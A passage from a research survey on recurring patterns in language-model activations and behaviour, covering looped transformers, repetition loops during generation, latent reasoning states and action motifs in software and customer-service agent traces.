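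Blayney and colleagues found that attention repeated too. When they compared the attention patterns of every pair of layers over eight loops, each layer's pattern was most similar to its own pattern in other loops. Plotting all the pairs gives diagonal stripes like those of a recurrence plot. They also prove that, with shared weights and bounded inputs, a layer's attention can change between loops by at most a constant times the change in its state. Ouro showed the stripes as well, so attention can repeat over several loops even while the state drifts. Its attention patterns changed when the loops continued far beyond the four used in training.

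The larger Ouro 2.6B also shows repetition within each loop. Its developers copied the smaller model's 24 layers to make 48, then continued training. The two halves still go through much the same sequence of attention patterns.

To explain why injection helps a model settle, Blayney and colleagues write one loop as

x(r + 1) = A x(r) + B e + N(x(r), e)

A carries the old state over directly, B brings in the input, and N contains the attention and feed-forward updates. The spectral radius of A is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If it is below 1, the part of the old state that A carries over fades with repeated loops. Without input injection, A leaves the state unchanged, so its spectral radius is exactly 1.

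After training, the radius was 0.48 for the retrofitted Llama, 0.45 and 0.52 for retrofitted versions of TinyLlama and OLMo-2, and 0.24 for Huginn. Blayney and colleagues warn that the equation does not hold for Huginn, which normalises its residual stream, so its low radius does not explain why it settles. Even in the other models, N also depends on the old state, so a radius below 1 does not prove convergence.

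Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers trained small versions of Parcae with a single number ρ in place of A, using at most 16 loops. With ρ = 0.25, the predictions and attention patterns stayed stable in later loops. With ρ = 1, the residual stream kept growing, the attention patterns drifted and the predictions got worse.

Untrained, randomly initialised networks with input injection also settled to fixed points under most of the normalisation schemes tested. A cycle across loops can therefore come from the architecture alone, just as the input letters alone produced recurring states in untrained recurrent networks.

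### False convergence and finished work

Cosine similarity can also mislead, as it did in some of the untrained networks without injection. Their residual stream grew without limit, so each new addition became small relative to the total. Judged by cosine similarity to the final state, the networks seemed to converge, but the vectors were still moving. Euclidean distance or vector length can be used to detect this growth.

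A state that has settled creates a different problem. When Newton's method computes the square root of 2, no value recurs while the estimate is improving. After that, every step gives 1.4142 to four decimal places. A search for similar states would find only these later steps, when the useful work is already done.

*Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) measured when tokens settle in a looped model of about 135 million parameters. The median token settled by the sixth loop, while about 10% of tokens were still changing at the eighth. Stopping each token once its output had stabilised reduced the average to 4.94 loops, with the same quality as running all tokens for eight. A motif search would therefore find very close matches among the later loops of settled tokens, even though those loops did not improve the output.

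The block may nevertheless have to keep computing to maintain its answer. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, ran Huginn for 16 loops and weakened the injected input partway through. When they reduced it to a quarter of its strength or less, even for only the last four loops, none of eight prompts kept its original next token. When they instead swapped in the input from a prompt that differed by one word, the answer changed to fit the new prompt in all 30 configurations. Huginn therefore keeps recomputing its answer from the input. A perfect motif here can be a real repeated computation that no longer produces anything new.

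Some states cycle as the layers repeat instead of settling. Geiping and colleagues saw certain tokens in Huginn follow orbits, particularly in numerical problems. Blayney and colleagues found orbits or steady drifts in only about 0.02% of tokens on GSM8K. The share rose to 0.14% with the long system prompt that Geiping and colleagues used. These figures depend on detection thresholds that Blayney and colleagues chose by looking at the trajectories.

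In models built for puzzles, an oscillation can be useful or wasteful. In *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, Park and Rusch (2026) removed a slowly fading oscillation once the state was close to a solution, and the rest of the state settled sooner. But in one of these models, suppressing the oscillation before the answer had stabilised made performance worse. The recurring motion is the same in both cases, so its shape alone is not enough to determine whether the network still needs it.

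### How a sound-looking method can miss the loop

Wang and Reid also tested directly whether a measurement could detect the shared weights. They calculated how a small change to one state alters a later state, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h(later) / ∂h(earlier)

In Ouro 2.6B, with the final state as the later state, the J matrices for the same layer in different loops had an average cosine similarity of 0.676, slightly below the 0.711 for all pairs of layers. If a network repeats an operation, its matrices for different loops should be similar, but a change in an early loop has to pass through more loops before it reaches the output, so the same layer has a different overall effect each time.

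The repetition appeared when Wang and Reid measured only as far as the end of a loop. Matching positions in different loops of Ouro had a similarity of 0.885, compared with 0.716 for mismatched positions. In Huginn, the similarity was 0.9991 for matching positions and 0.43 when the comparison was off by one loop. Part of Huginn's near-perfect score may come from its state settling, because the same layers respond the same way to small changes around the same state. Ouro's matrices also became more alike in later loops.

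A negative result from an ordinary transformer is hard to interpret if the measurement runs all the way to the output, because the same measurement does not detect the loop in a model known to have one.

### Does Huginn reason in steps?

Applying the same rule repeatedly does not necessarily amount to step-by-step reasoning. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for such reasoning in Huginn by having it answer arithmetic questions without showing its work. They read its states with the logit lens and with a "coda lens", which first passes each state through the coda.

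Over 16 loops and 100 questions, the rank of the model's eventual answer rose and fell with every pass through the four-layer block. The fourth layer gave the worst readings with the logit lens and the best with the coda lens. From one fourth-layer state, the logit lens produced words such as "friendships", while the coda lens produced digits. The four-layer cycle comes from the model, but which layers appear to be doing arithmetic depends on the lens.

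Lu and colleagues looked for separate steps using questions like 2 × 3 + 1, where the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7. They kept 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate result and answer were different single digits. If Huginn worked in steps, the 6 should have become likely before the 7. Instead, both rose quickly in the first few loops, and the answer generally ranked higher. In most examples the two swapped ranks around the sixth loop, which could mean that the model re-evaluates its answer, but the researchers did not test this.

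More loops also brought little benefit. Without written reasoning steps, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 3.1% with 4 loops to 4.9% with 32, and did not improve further with up to 256. With written reasoning steps, accuracy was 24.9% under strict marking and 38.1% under lenient marking.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their tools might miss subtle or distributed reasoning. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, shows how easily this can happen in two Ouro models and two ordinary Qwen models. A digit from the question leaves a trace in the state at the end of the prompt, but a standard probe (a classifier trained on such states) identified it only 12% to 27% of the time, with chance at 10%. Comparing prompts that differed only in that digit raised average accuracy to at least 79% in every model. Other differences between the questions had hidden the digit from the probe.

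Merin also looked in Ouro 1.4B for an intermediate result that the model doesn't write out, and found a faint trace that varied with the operation in the question. Swapping this part of the state between problems changed the answer's last digit in 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for a random swap. This leaves open whether the model uses the trace.

Networks that reuse their layers can learn to work in steps, at least when trained for the purpose. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) tested models that follow a chain of links through a graph. The researchers made matched pairs of graphs that differed in the links at one depth, then transplanted states between them. In one of three model designs, links near the start of the chain affected the answer from early steps on, while deeper links affected it only at later steps. A step-by-step search should produce this pattern, although each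 step covered more than one link.

### One block with changing roles

*Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest control, an image classifier that applies one transformer block 12 times, with no input injection. It reached 77.9% accuracy, compared with 78.9% for a standard model with 12 separate blocks and ten times as many parameters. A narrower version reached only 68.1%, compared with 78.2% for its standard counterpart.

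In an ordinary network, an attention head in layer 3 has no natural counterpart in layer 9. This network uses the same heads at every step, so Byra and colleagues could follow what each one does over time. They checked whether the strongest attention fell inside the outline of the object in the image. The heads did this best around the middle of the 12 steps and less well afterwards. Classification accuracy stayed low for about six steps, then rose sharply and kept improving as the attention became less focused on the object. Three individual neurons that the researchers examined also changed, responding mainly to simple textures in early steps and to more structured patterns later.

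They then tested whether different steps need different parts of the weights. The researchers split each weight matrix into independent directions and estimated how much each direction mattered at each step. In the matrix that produces the values for attention, they removed 60% of the directions without retraining. Accuracy was about 54% when they chose which directions to remove separately for each step, and 23% when they removed the same ones at every step. Accuracy also fell when they applied the choices made for each step to the wrong steps. Many directions mattered at most steps, but the block uses its weights differently as the state changes.

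A network can therefore apply the same rule 12 times without doing the same job each time. In ordinary language models, the first half of the layers tends to collect possible answers and the second half to choose between them. This difference is now a weaker argument against repetition, because a single rule acting on a changing state could in principle produce both stages.

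## What recurs when a model reads its own output?

A pattern in a model's activations may come from whoever wrote the document it is reading, but when the model generates the text, any repetition in that text comes from the model and needs explaining. The generation axis differs from the token axis because each chosen token is fed into the next step, though a recording of the activations doesn't show this feedback.

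### Replaying a transcript

If a researcher records a model's activations while it writes 500 tokens, then feeds the finished transcript back in as a prompt, the second pass reproduces the recorded series, apart from rounding errors. This is because each vector depends only on the tokens up to its own position, and those tokens have not changed. Since the series is the same whether the model is writing the text or reading it, the series alone cannot show that one choice affected the next.

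Writing a transcript and reading it back produce different vectors only when something changes. If a researcher swaps one word in the transcript and replays it, the swap can affect later vectors only through attention, because the other words stay the same. If the model instead continues writing from the swapped word, it may also choose different words. The difference between the two runs measures the feedback from those new word choices.

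Jaca and colleagues tested live generation by comparing pairs of runs of a reasoning model, using greedy decoding and adding tiny random disturbances to the prompt's token vectors. In about 90% of the pairs, the two runs at first produced the same tokens, and their hidden states sometimes moved closer together. Then one run produced a different token, and the distance between their hidden states jumped. The disturbance could not have caused such a jump in a replay, where the text is fixed.

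They also limited attention to the last w tokens. With w = 1, the runs never diverged, but with other very small windows they diverged almost at once. With intermediate windows they again stayed together, because the window had filled with identical tokens and no longer included the disturbed prompt. With large windows they diverged, but later. A disturbance therefore has to stay within the attention window until it changes which token is chosen. Rounding errors can also change this choice, so a live experiment needs many runs, while a replay needs only one.

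### Repetition loops

The clearest motif on the generation axis is the repetition loop, in which a model writes the same words over and over. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) distinguishes tight loops from soft ones. A tight loop is an exact motif in the text, with a block of 5 to 40 tokens repeating at least three times at the end. A soft loop is an approximate motif, with at least four consecutive lines that match once the detector ignores list markers, capitalization and spacing.

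Farid measured how hard loops are to leave in two small models, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M. Each model continued 40 prompts for 320 tokens with greedy decoding, and 37 of the 40 continuations ended in a loop. In one loop, GPT-2 repeated the sentence "He was a man of great wealth and power."

To leave a loop, the sampler has to pick a token other than the one that continues it. At each step,

chance of leaving = S / (1 + S), where S = sum of exp(−gap / T) over all other tokens

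The gap is the score of the loop's token minus the score of the other token, and T is the temperature. With only one other token and a gap of 2, the chance of leaving the loop is 12% at T = 1 and 1.8% at T = 0.5. Raising the gap to 4 at T = 0.5 reduces the chance to 0.03%.

The text inside a loop is known in advance, so the next-token scores recorded in one greedy run are enough to calculate the exact chance of staying in the loop at any temperature. Live sampling agreed with these calculations to within 0.07. Only live generation can show what the model would write after leaving the loop.

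At low temperatures, the chance of leaving a loop during one cycle is roughly proportional to exp(−smallest gap / T). The same law describes how often random shaking throws a particle out of a well, where the smallest gap corresponds to the height of the barrier. Farid estimated the barrier from how the chance of leaving changes with temperature, with a typical error of 6% to 7%. But Farid points out that the law follows almost directly from the softmax formula, so we learn little about the network from the good fit. The barrier's changes during a loop are more informative.

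| Measurement | GPT-2 | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of a loop | 23 tokens | 22 tokens |
| Median barrier in the second cycle | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Median barrier in the sixth cycle | 2.33 | 1.83 |
| Sampled texts that end in a loop at T = 0.3 | 68% | 74% |
| Sampled texts that end in a loop at T = 0.5 | 27% | 48% |
| Sampled texts that end in a loop at T = 0.7 | 6% or fewer | 6% or fewer |

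The barrier to leaving a loop was higher in the sixth cycle than in the second in all 36 GPT-2 loops that could be compared, and in 35 of 37 Pythia loops. In most loops it then levelled off, at a median of about 4.2 in GPT-2 and 3.6 in Pythia. A model with a finite barrier will eventually leave the loop at any temperature above zero, so whether a loop is permanent depends on how long the model keeps writing. GPT-2 had an even chance of escaping within one cycle at a temperature of 0.67, and within 1,024 cycles at 0.40. Larger models had higher barriers, rising from 3.0 in the Pythia model with 70 million parameters to 4.8 in the one with one billion.

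Samplers that discard unlikely tokens can make a loop permanent. Nucleus sampling, for example, keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach a set probability, such as 0.9. If the loop's next token reaches 0.9 by itself at every step, no alternative remains. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) shows that subtracting a fixed penalty of 1, 2 or 3 from the repeated token's score only raises the probability it needs before the penalty, to 0.961, 0.985 or 0.9945. A penalty that grows with each repetition can exceed the rise in the token's score if the penalty's upper limit is high enough.

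Training is one possible explanation for that confidence. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) used an artificial graph task in which one training example in a thousand was a trace that only loops. This barely affected the start of a generation, but once the model had looped for a while, the probability of looping again rose towards 1. So few examples are enough because ordinary traces rarely return to the start many times in a row. If an ordinary trace returns with probability 0.3 each time, five returns in a row mean a 29% chance that the trace is one of the looping ones, and ten mean a 99% chance.

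By the replay argument, pasting the same repeated sentences into a prompt would raise the model's confidence in the same way. The barrier grows because of how the model reads repeated text, and generation differs only in that the model writes the repetitions itself.

### Why the state never quite returns

When a model gets stuck in a loop, its words repeat exactly but its activations don't, because each copy lengthens the context. If the prompt has 20 tokens, each copy has 10, and attention spreads evenly over all of them, the prompt receives 20/140 = 14.3% of the attention after 12 copies and 20/150 = 13.3% after 13. The same word therefore gets a slightly different vector in the next copy.

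Farid measured the distance between each last-layer state and the state one period earlier, relative to the average length of the states. In GPT-2, the median distance fell from 0.51 in the first cycle to 0.013 in the twelfth. In Pythia, it fell from 0.060 to 0.008. In both models, it then stayed near 0.01 instead of reaching zero.

A search of the activations would find these loops if it tolerated differences of a few percent, but would miss them if it required exact matches. The text repeats exactly from the second copy on, but the states keep getting closer to each other for several more cycles, at about the same pace as the barrier rises. The distance between matching windows could therefore indicate how firmly a loop holds, which the text alone does not show.

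### Breaking a loop

Farid tried to break loops in GPT-2 with three controllers. The first raised the temperature whenever a loop appeared. At a base temperature of 0.3, this cut the share of looping texts from 68% to 6%, but 94% of the texts still repeated more four-token phrases than 95% of human passages do. The second deleted the loop, banned its first token at that position and resampled at a temperature of 0.5. It removed every exact loop, but 91% of the texts remained repetitive. The third adjusted the temperature after every token, using recent repetition and surprise. Between 21% and 83% of its texts were coherent, depending on the starting temperature, compared with 82% at a fixed temperature of 0.8.

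Farid argues that the trap lies in the context, while the controllers change only the randomness of the sampling. This does not quite fit the controller that deleted the loop, since it removed the repeated text from the context. A simpler explanation may be that this controller resampled at a temperature of 0.5, at which GPT-2 tends to repeat itself anyway.

Other researchers intervene on the network's state. *LoopGuard* (2026) changes the stored keys and values through which attention reads earlier tokens. *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics* (2026) compares what a layer adds to the residual stream from one generated token to the next, then suppresses the unusual contributions. Suppressing them reduced repetition in vision-language models, ordinary language models and reasoning models. This result is better evidence of an internal cause than a matching pattern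 alone, because changing the activations changed the text.

Activations may show signs of a loop before the text repeats. In six examples in *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026), they moved towards the region typical of repetition while the model was writing the phrase for the first time. A motif search cannot give this early warning, because a motif must occur twice. The warning would be useful only if activations rarely entered that region during ordinary text.

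*Circular Reasoning* (2026) finds another early sign of repetition in reasoning models. Just before a model starts repeating statements, words such as "But" and "Wait" become more frequent and receive a larger share of attention. The paper concludes that self-reinforcing attention drives these loops. But it also finds that loops tend to start when the reasoning reaches an impasse, and an impasse could cause both the hesitant words and the loop.

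### Recurrence plots and chaos

Farid uses recurrence plots to look for less regular repetition, as do Jaca and colleagues. For the series A, B, C, A, B, C, such a plot has dots at (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 6) because the items at those positions match, and the dots form a diagonal line. A permanent loop gives long parallel lines one period apart, and random noise gives scattered dots. A chaotic system gives many short lines, because it comes near an earlier state, follows the earlier path for a while and then departs from it.

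Determinism is the share of dots that lie on diagonal lines. In Farid's plots of GPT-2's last-layer states, median determinism was 0.67 at T = 0.3, where nearly every run ended in a loop. It fell to 0.32 at T = 0.9 and to 0.17 at T = 1.6, where the text was incoherent. For an oscillating mass on a spring, determinism also fell as noise increased, from 0.97 to 0.48 to 0.42. The measure distinguishes coherent from incoherent text, which a frequency spectrum barely did. However, Farid counted lines as short as two dots, so coherent text could score higher just because it reuses short phrases.

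Jaca and colleagues compared their reasoning model with the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of air currents and a standard example of chaos. Plots of the first layer contained mostly isolated dots. Plots of the last layer had many short diagonals of varying length, like those of the Lorenz system. Some also had a regular grid, which came from lists and repeated templates in the text. Blocks along the main diagonal marked stretches where the model stayed on one subject. A motif search would mostly discard these blocks as trivial matches.

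The short diagonals are weak evidence for chaos. Jaca and colleagues fixed the share of dots at 3% or 5% of the pairs, which guarantees dots in any series. At 3%, a series of 1,000 states gets about 15,000 dots even if it never truly returns to an earlier state, so only their arrangement is informative. Verbatim repetition probably does not explain the whole arrangement, since a repeated phrase should form a line in the first layer too. Slow change might explain it, because if states i and j are close and the states following each change slowly, i + 1 and j + 1 will also be close, which gives a diagonal without any repeated procedure.

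The disturbed runs also fail to show whether the system is chaotic. In a chaotic system, nearby paths separate exponentially. Here, the distance between paths mostly jumped when a token changed, and exponential curves fitted it poorly. Jaca and colleagues accept that this prevents a reliable estimate of the rate of separation. They also point to the states staying within bounds, but the model's normalisation layers would keep them bounded with or without chaos.

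Chaotic motion never settles into an exact cycle. A greedy model with a fixed context length has a finite number of possible contexts, so it must eventually repeat one and then cycle forever. That number is far too large for the repetition to matter in practice, but because the model must eventually cycle, a recording of about 3,000 tokens can only resemble chaos.

The result also depends on the choice of distance measure. The runs separated gradually under some measures and in a sudden step under others. The estimated dimension of the trajectory also changed with the measure. Jaca and colleagues offer this dimension as a sign of fractal structure, but they treat it as a rough indicator, not a property of the model. The plots support the narrower conclusion that late-layer states follow earlier stretches of the trajectory for several tokens at a time, while first-layer states rarely do.

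Jaca and colleagues also found that distances between single hidden states were noisy and poorly matched differences in meaning, so they averaged over windows of 16 tokens or used whole sentences.

### Reasoning as switching between states

Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, take the sentence as their step. They recorded one layer's residual stream at the last token of each sentence in a model's written reasoning. A small network compressed each vector into a code, z, and learned to give neighbouring sentences similar codes. They then fitted a switching system:

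z(t + 1) = A_s z(t) + b_s + noise

The hidden state s selects one of a few linear rules, and a table of probabilities determines which state comes next. A writer might stay in a "calculating" state for six sentences, switch to "checking" for two, then return. The fitted states partly matched such stages. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, one state covered 78% of the sentences that expressed uncertainty and 68% of those that checked earlier work.

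Harrasse and colleagues compared ordinary models with versions trained for reasoning. The table gives averages over four benchmarks, with the ordinary model first in each pair of numbers.

| Model | States in effective use | Chance of staying, number of states chosen by fit | Chance of staying, five states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 4.6 and 4.7 | 0.70 and 0.82 | 0.72 and 0.80 |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 2.6 and 5.3 | 0.78 and 0.79 | 0.61 and 0.82 |
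| Qwen, 14B | 3.0 and 5.8 | 0.78 and 0.77 | 0.66 and 0.81 |

With five states for every model, the reasoning versions of the Qwen models were more persistent than the ordinary ones on every benchmark. They were no more persistent when the number of states was fitted to the data, but then the number could differ between models, and it is easier to stay in one of three broad states than in one of six narrow ones.

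Fitting too many states can also hide persistence. Suppose a system has only one state, so its chance of staying there is 1. If the fitted model splits that state into two identical copies and switches between them at random, its predictions stay the same but the chance of staying falls to 0.5. Harrasse and colleagues prove a general version of this, so a measured persistence means little unless we also know the number of states.

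Several controls support the result. Removing the statistical assumption that favours staying in the same state made almost no difference. The gap between ordinary and reasoning models also remained when the compressing network was trained on random pairs of sentences instead of neighbouring ones. Shuffling the sentences shortened the average stretch in one state from 8.0 to 3.0 sentences in the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on school mathematics. It also made the switching system predict worse than a single linear rule. In the original order, the switching system had a modest advantage over the single rule, explaining 3.5 to 11.6 percentage points more of the variance on the two mathematics benchmarks.

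These controls don't show whether the persistence comes from the network or from its text. Neighbouring sentences usually share a subject, and a reasoning model may write longer stretches of calculation or checking. Shuffling destroys the order of the text along with the order of the activations. Replaying the reasoning model's transcript through an ordinary model could separate the two explanations. If the ordinary model's activations persist for just as long, the text is enough to produce the effect; otherwise, the reasoning model must process the same words differently.

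Harrasse and colleagues also intervened during generation. Every 20 tokens, they nudged an ordinary model's activations towards the state that its reasoning version would probably enter next. They tested this on problems that the ordinary model had failed in all eight attempts. With steering, at least one of eight attempts succeeded on 22% to 60% of these problems. The comparison figure of zero comes from this selection, not from new unsteered attempts. Even without steering, a model with a 10% chance of solving a problem would fail eight times in a row 43% of the time, and would then have a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight new attempts. Comparisons with new unsteered attempts and with random nudges would show how much steering towards the reasoning model's states contributed.

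### Token, sentence or reasoning move

The right time step depends on the kind of repetition being looked for. Farid gave a small reasoning model, Qwen3-0.6B, 18 school mathematics problems and up to 1,024 tokens for each. At a sampling temperature of 0.2, it never fell into an exact loop, but it kept returning to the same reasoning step in slightly different words, such as "Wait, let me check again", and 13 of the 18 attempts ran out of tokens. A search for repeated strings of tokens would miss much of this. Comparing sentence vectors could find it, because two sentences that announce a check may have similar vectors even if one has six tokens and the other fifteen.

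Using one vector per sentence can also hide a loop. If a model repeats one ten-token sentence, the token series contains a clear ten-step motif, but the sentence series is almost flat, like that of a settled looped model recorded once per loop. If the model repeats digits without ever reaching a full stop, the sentence series stops growing. Jaca and colleagues saw a milder effect of this kind when they used one vector per sentence and the sudden jumps between their token-level trajectories became gradual changes.

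The choice of vector also matters. Harrasse and colleagues found that the last token of a sentence separated the states more clearly than an average over the whole sentence. That token is usually a punctuation mark, so differences between final words don't dominate the comparison. But clearer separation is also what they were looking for, so it isn't independent evidence that the sentence is the natural unit of reasoning.

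*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) uses a larger unit, the reasoning move, and divides the model's reasoning into defining the problem, a first attempt to break it down, one or more cycles of reconsideration and a final decision. Its annotators labelled 100 examples from each of four tasks. The opening and closing moves took similar amounts of text across tasks, and the cycles of reconsideration accounted for most of the difference in length. In some cycles the model tried a new approach, and in others it went over one it had already examined.

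Such labels can reveal a recurrence that spans hundreds of tokens and is worded differently each time. They can also create a false one, because two passages labelled "reconsideration" count as a match even if one corrects an error and the other only restates the answer. The activations within the two passages could help tell these cases apart, but the passages may differ greatly in length, so comparing them would require stretching or compressing one to fit the other.

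## What recurs over an agent's actions, and whose pattern is it?

A reasoning model that works alone writes every word of its transcript, but an agent's transcript also contains replies from outside the model. For example, an agent repairing a program may want to know which parts of the code call a function named foo, so it runs a search and gets back a list of files. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, define an episode as a series of such steps:

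(t(1), a(1), r(1)), (t(2), a(2), r(2)), …, (t(n), a(n), r(n))

Here t is the agent's written thought, a is its action, and r is the action's result, which other researchers call an observation.

The simplest way to condense a step is to label its action, for example as "search" or "run tests". A text encoder, a separate model that turns text into vectors called embeddings, can represent the wording of the action and the result. The researcher can also record the agent's own activations at a chosen token, such as the last token of each tool call. Most published work on recurring patterns along the action axis uses labels or text embeddings, not activations. This work shows what agents do repeatedly, but a repeated action may not come from a repeated computation in the network.

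### Four-step patterns in software repair

Bouzenia and Pradel took 40 episodes from each of three bug-fixing agents, RepairAgent, AutoCodeRover and OpenHands, 2,822 steps in total. They sorted the actions into eight categories, including exploring files, searching, generating a fix and running tests, and left out the 8.3% that fitted none of them. They then counted every run of four consecutive labels, which amounts to an exact motif search with m = 4. They also tried runs of five and six, but chose four because it gave the richest set of recurring patterns.

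In successful RepairAgent episodes, fixes tended to alternate with exploring or explaining the code, while failed episodes often contained one fix after another. Failed OpenHands episodes tended to cycle between exploring and searching. RepairAgent also repeated an action unchanged in 11.3% of pairs of neighbouring actions in failed episodes, compared with 5.3% in successful ones.

Part of this contrast follows from how episodes end. RepairAgent stops when it finds a fix or reaches its limit of 40 steps, and its failed episodes lasted about 40 steps on average, compared with 22 for successful ones. An agent that fixes the bug on the first attempt cannot produce four fixes in a row, so the pattern may be a result of failing rather than a cause of it.

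Labels also hide differences between actions. On one bug, RepairAgent found a plausible fix, then submitted an empty one by mistake while trying to refine the first, and continued until step 38. Both fixes are labeled "generate fix".

Some patterns come from the framework, the program around the model that supplies its tools, instructions and workflow. RepairAgent's framework requires a test after every fix, so "generate fix, run tests" will recur whatever the model would have chosen. AutoCodeRover's workflow has no testing stage, so a series of untested fixes is weak evidence about its model. Because the three agents also use different models, comparing them can't separate a model's habits from a framework's rules.

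### Would another model do the same?

The main objection to treating an action motif as a property of a network is that the tools, tasks and prompts may have produced it. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for this objection. It turns the records of agents on 12 public datasets into finite-state automata, which are diagrams of states with arrows for the permitted moves.

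Each kind of activity becomes one state, and the start is another. An arrow leads from one activity to another if the second directly followed the first in the records, but the method drops most arrows found only once. From the episode "user, search, edit, search, execute", the method would draw an arrow from search to edit and another back to search, so a repeated cycle of actions becomes a loop in the diagram. The 12 automata had between 7 and 43 states.

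One of the benchmarks, Tau2-Bench, tests customer-service agents for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. It includes records from four models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) that worked on the same tasks with the same tools. Cho and colleagues built one automaton per domain from all four models' records, and each automaton could follow every step of every model's episodes in that domain. They concluded that, within these tasks, the framework shapes the structure of behaviour more than the model does.

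The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because a pooled automaton contains the arrows of every model used to build it. If one model always edits after a search and another always runs a test, the pooled automaton has both arrows and follows both models perfectly, even though they behave differently. A more informative test is to build an automaton from one model's records and use it to follow another's.

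| Tau2-Bench domain | Share of steps that another model's automaton can follow | Failure prediction, same model | Failure prediction, another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 96.2% | 0.926 | 0.773 |
| Retail | 97.2% | 0.749 | 0.681 |
| Telecoms | 99.0% | 0.956 | 0.905 |

Even in this stricter test, the automata could follow nearly all the steps. The models also shared 80% to 92% of the transitions. When Cho and colleagues replayed records from one dataset through an automaton built from another, it could follow at most 51% of the steps. Changing the environment therefore made far more difference than changing the model, though many steps must have failed simply because the datasets have different tools.

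Some of the shared transitions come from the format of the conversation. A tool's result has to follow a tool call, and a customer's reply follows the agent's message. Any model in this set-up will produce these pairs. They also help explain why the automata rejected at least 99.9% of shuffled episodes, since shuffling breaks up the pairs.

The failure scores in the table are AUROC values, the probability that a classifier correctly ranks a randomly chosen pair of one failed and one successful episode; guessing gives 0.5. The classifiers used features such as how often an episode visited each state and how unusual its transitions were. Their average score fell from 0.877 on the model they were trained on to 0.786 on another model. The models therefore seem to make many of the same moves but differ in which uses of those moves signal failure.

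An automaton of this kind also keeps no record of anything before the latest activity. Its predictions match those of a simple table of neighbouring pairs to within 0.0009 bits. It therefore can't establish that models share longer motifs, as two made-up episodes of searches (S), edits (E) and tests (T) show:

S E S T S E S T

S E S E S T S T

In both episodes, S leads to E twice, E leads to S twice, S leads to T twice and T leads to S once. They would produce the same automaton with the same probabilities, but only the upper episode repeats a four-step pattern. Similarly, four models could have all the same transitions and still differ in the four-step patterns they repeat.

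Cho and colleagues' entropy measurements give some idea of how much patterns of greater length might matter. In records from SWE-agent, a coding agent, the uncertainty about the next activity was 2.16 bits without any context, 1.06 bits given the latest activity, and 0.80 bits given the latest two. Adding a third lowered it only to 0.79 bits. Most of the predictable order therefore spans two or three activities. A rare, longer motif could still exist, because it would hardly affect the average.

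### Changing the framework or the task

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, separated the effects of models and frameworks on a much larger scale. They analysed 64,380 attempts to resolve real software issues from the SWE-bench benchmark, made by 126 combinations of model and framework. Three of the models each appeared in six to eight frameworks, so differences between one model's records had to come from the framework. To compare models, they took 33 that all ran in one framework, mini-swe-agent.

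Ma and colleagues found that changing the framework while keeping the model fixed made a large difference to every feature of the actions they measured. The model mattered too, as weaker models in mini-swe-agent tended to stop after a short series of steps, while stronger ones explored for more than 40.

The same behaviour could also be associated with opposite outcomes. A lower error rate went with success in 47 combinations and with failure in 48. Running a test after changing the code also went with success in some combinations and failure in others. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because a long series of actions after an error may mean that an exploratory agent is lost, or that an agent built around editing and testing is persisting with a repair. The same motif in two agents' labels therefore may not have the same function in both. Success was more consistently associated with shorter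 episodes and with fewer returns to earlier work, in at least 88% of combinations.

Ma and colleagues then asked what determines how strongly a feature predicts success. For the number of turns, the framework explained 64% of the variation between combinations, and the model family explained 10%. The framework explained 2.1 to 6.4 times as much as the model family for all seven features that passed a permutation check. However, neither clearly explained the variation for the mix of actions, and the model mattered more among agents with long, exploratory episodes. Many pairings of model and framework are missing because the records come mainly from a public leaderboard, to which developers submit their best combinations.

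The task can produce shared patterns as well. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, studied 22 models that each attempted 108 tasks three times, and measured the overlap between the tools used in different runs:

overlap = number of tools in both runs / number of tools in either run

If one run uses search, read and edit, and another uses search, read and email, they share two of four tools, an overlap of 0.5. In 58% of the tasks, successful runs by different models had an average overlap above 0.6. Lee attributes this to the tasks, because an agent has to read a file before it can edit it, whichever model it uses. But selecting only successful runs makes some overlap inevitable. If a task requires sending an email, every successful run will use the email tool, even if the models approach the task quite differently.

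Lee also compared runs of the same model on the same task, in 488 cases where some runs succeeded and others failed. The successful runs were closer to the task's usual set of tools, by 0.060 on the same scale. Because the model and task were fixed, Lee attributes the difference to the random sampling of tokens, and interprets departures from the usual tools as a cause of failure. However, the gap was not detectable in the first half of the runs, and an agent may turn to unusual tools because it is already failing. In either case, a pattern can differ between two episodes without any difference in the network or its surroundings.

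### Does the order of the steps matter?

Lee's measure ignores the order in which an agent uses its tools. If order carries little information, finding a motif may be no more useful than counting the actions. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) tested this in *Divergent Paths* by predicting whether an agent would succeed.

Gill and colleagues ran each agent 50 times per task and kept the tasks on which it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. They used a text encoder, rather than the agent's own activations, to turn every action and observation into a vector of 3,072 numbers. They then joined the two vectors for each step and grouped similar steps from all the runs of a task into clusters. Each run became a series of cluster numbers, which are like labels but came from the data.

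A simple classifier was trained on about 33 runs of each task to predict success, then tested on the rest. With n = 1, it used only how often each cluster occurred. With n = 2, it could also use pairs of consecutive clusters, and with n = 5, sequences of up to five. The other benchmarks were BFCLv3, which tests function calling over several turns, and AgentClinic, in which an agent interviews and diagnoses a simulated patient. The scores are AUROC values.

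| Benchmark | Model | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
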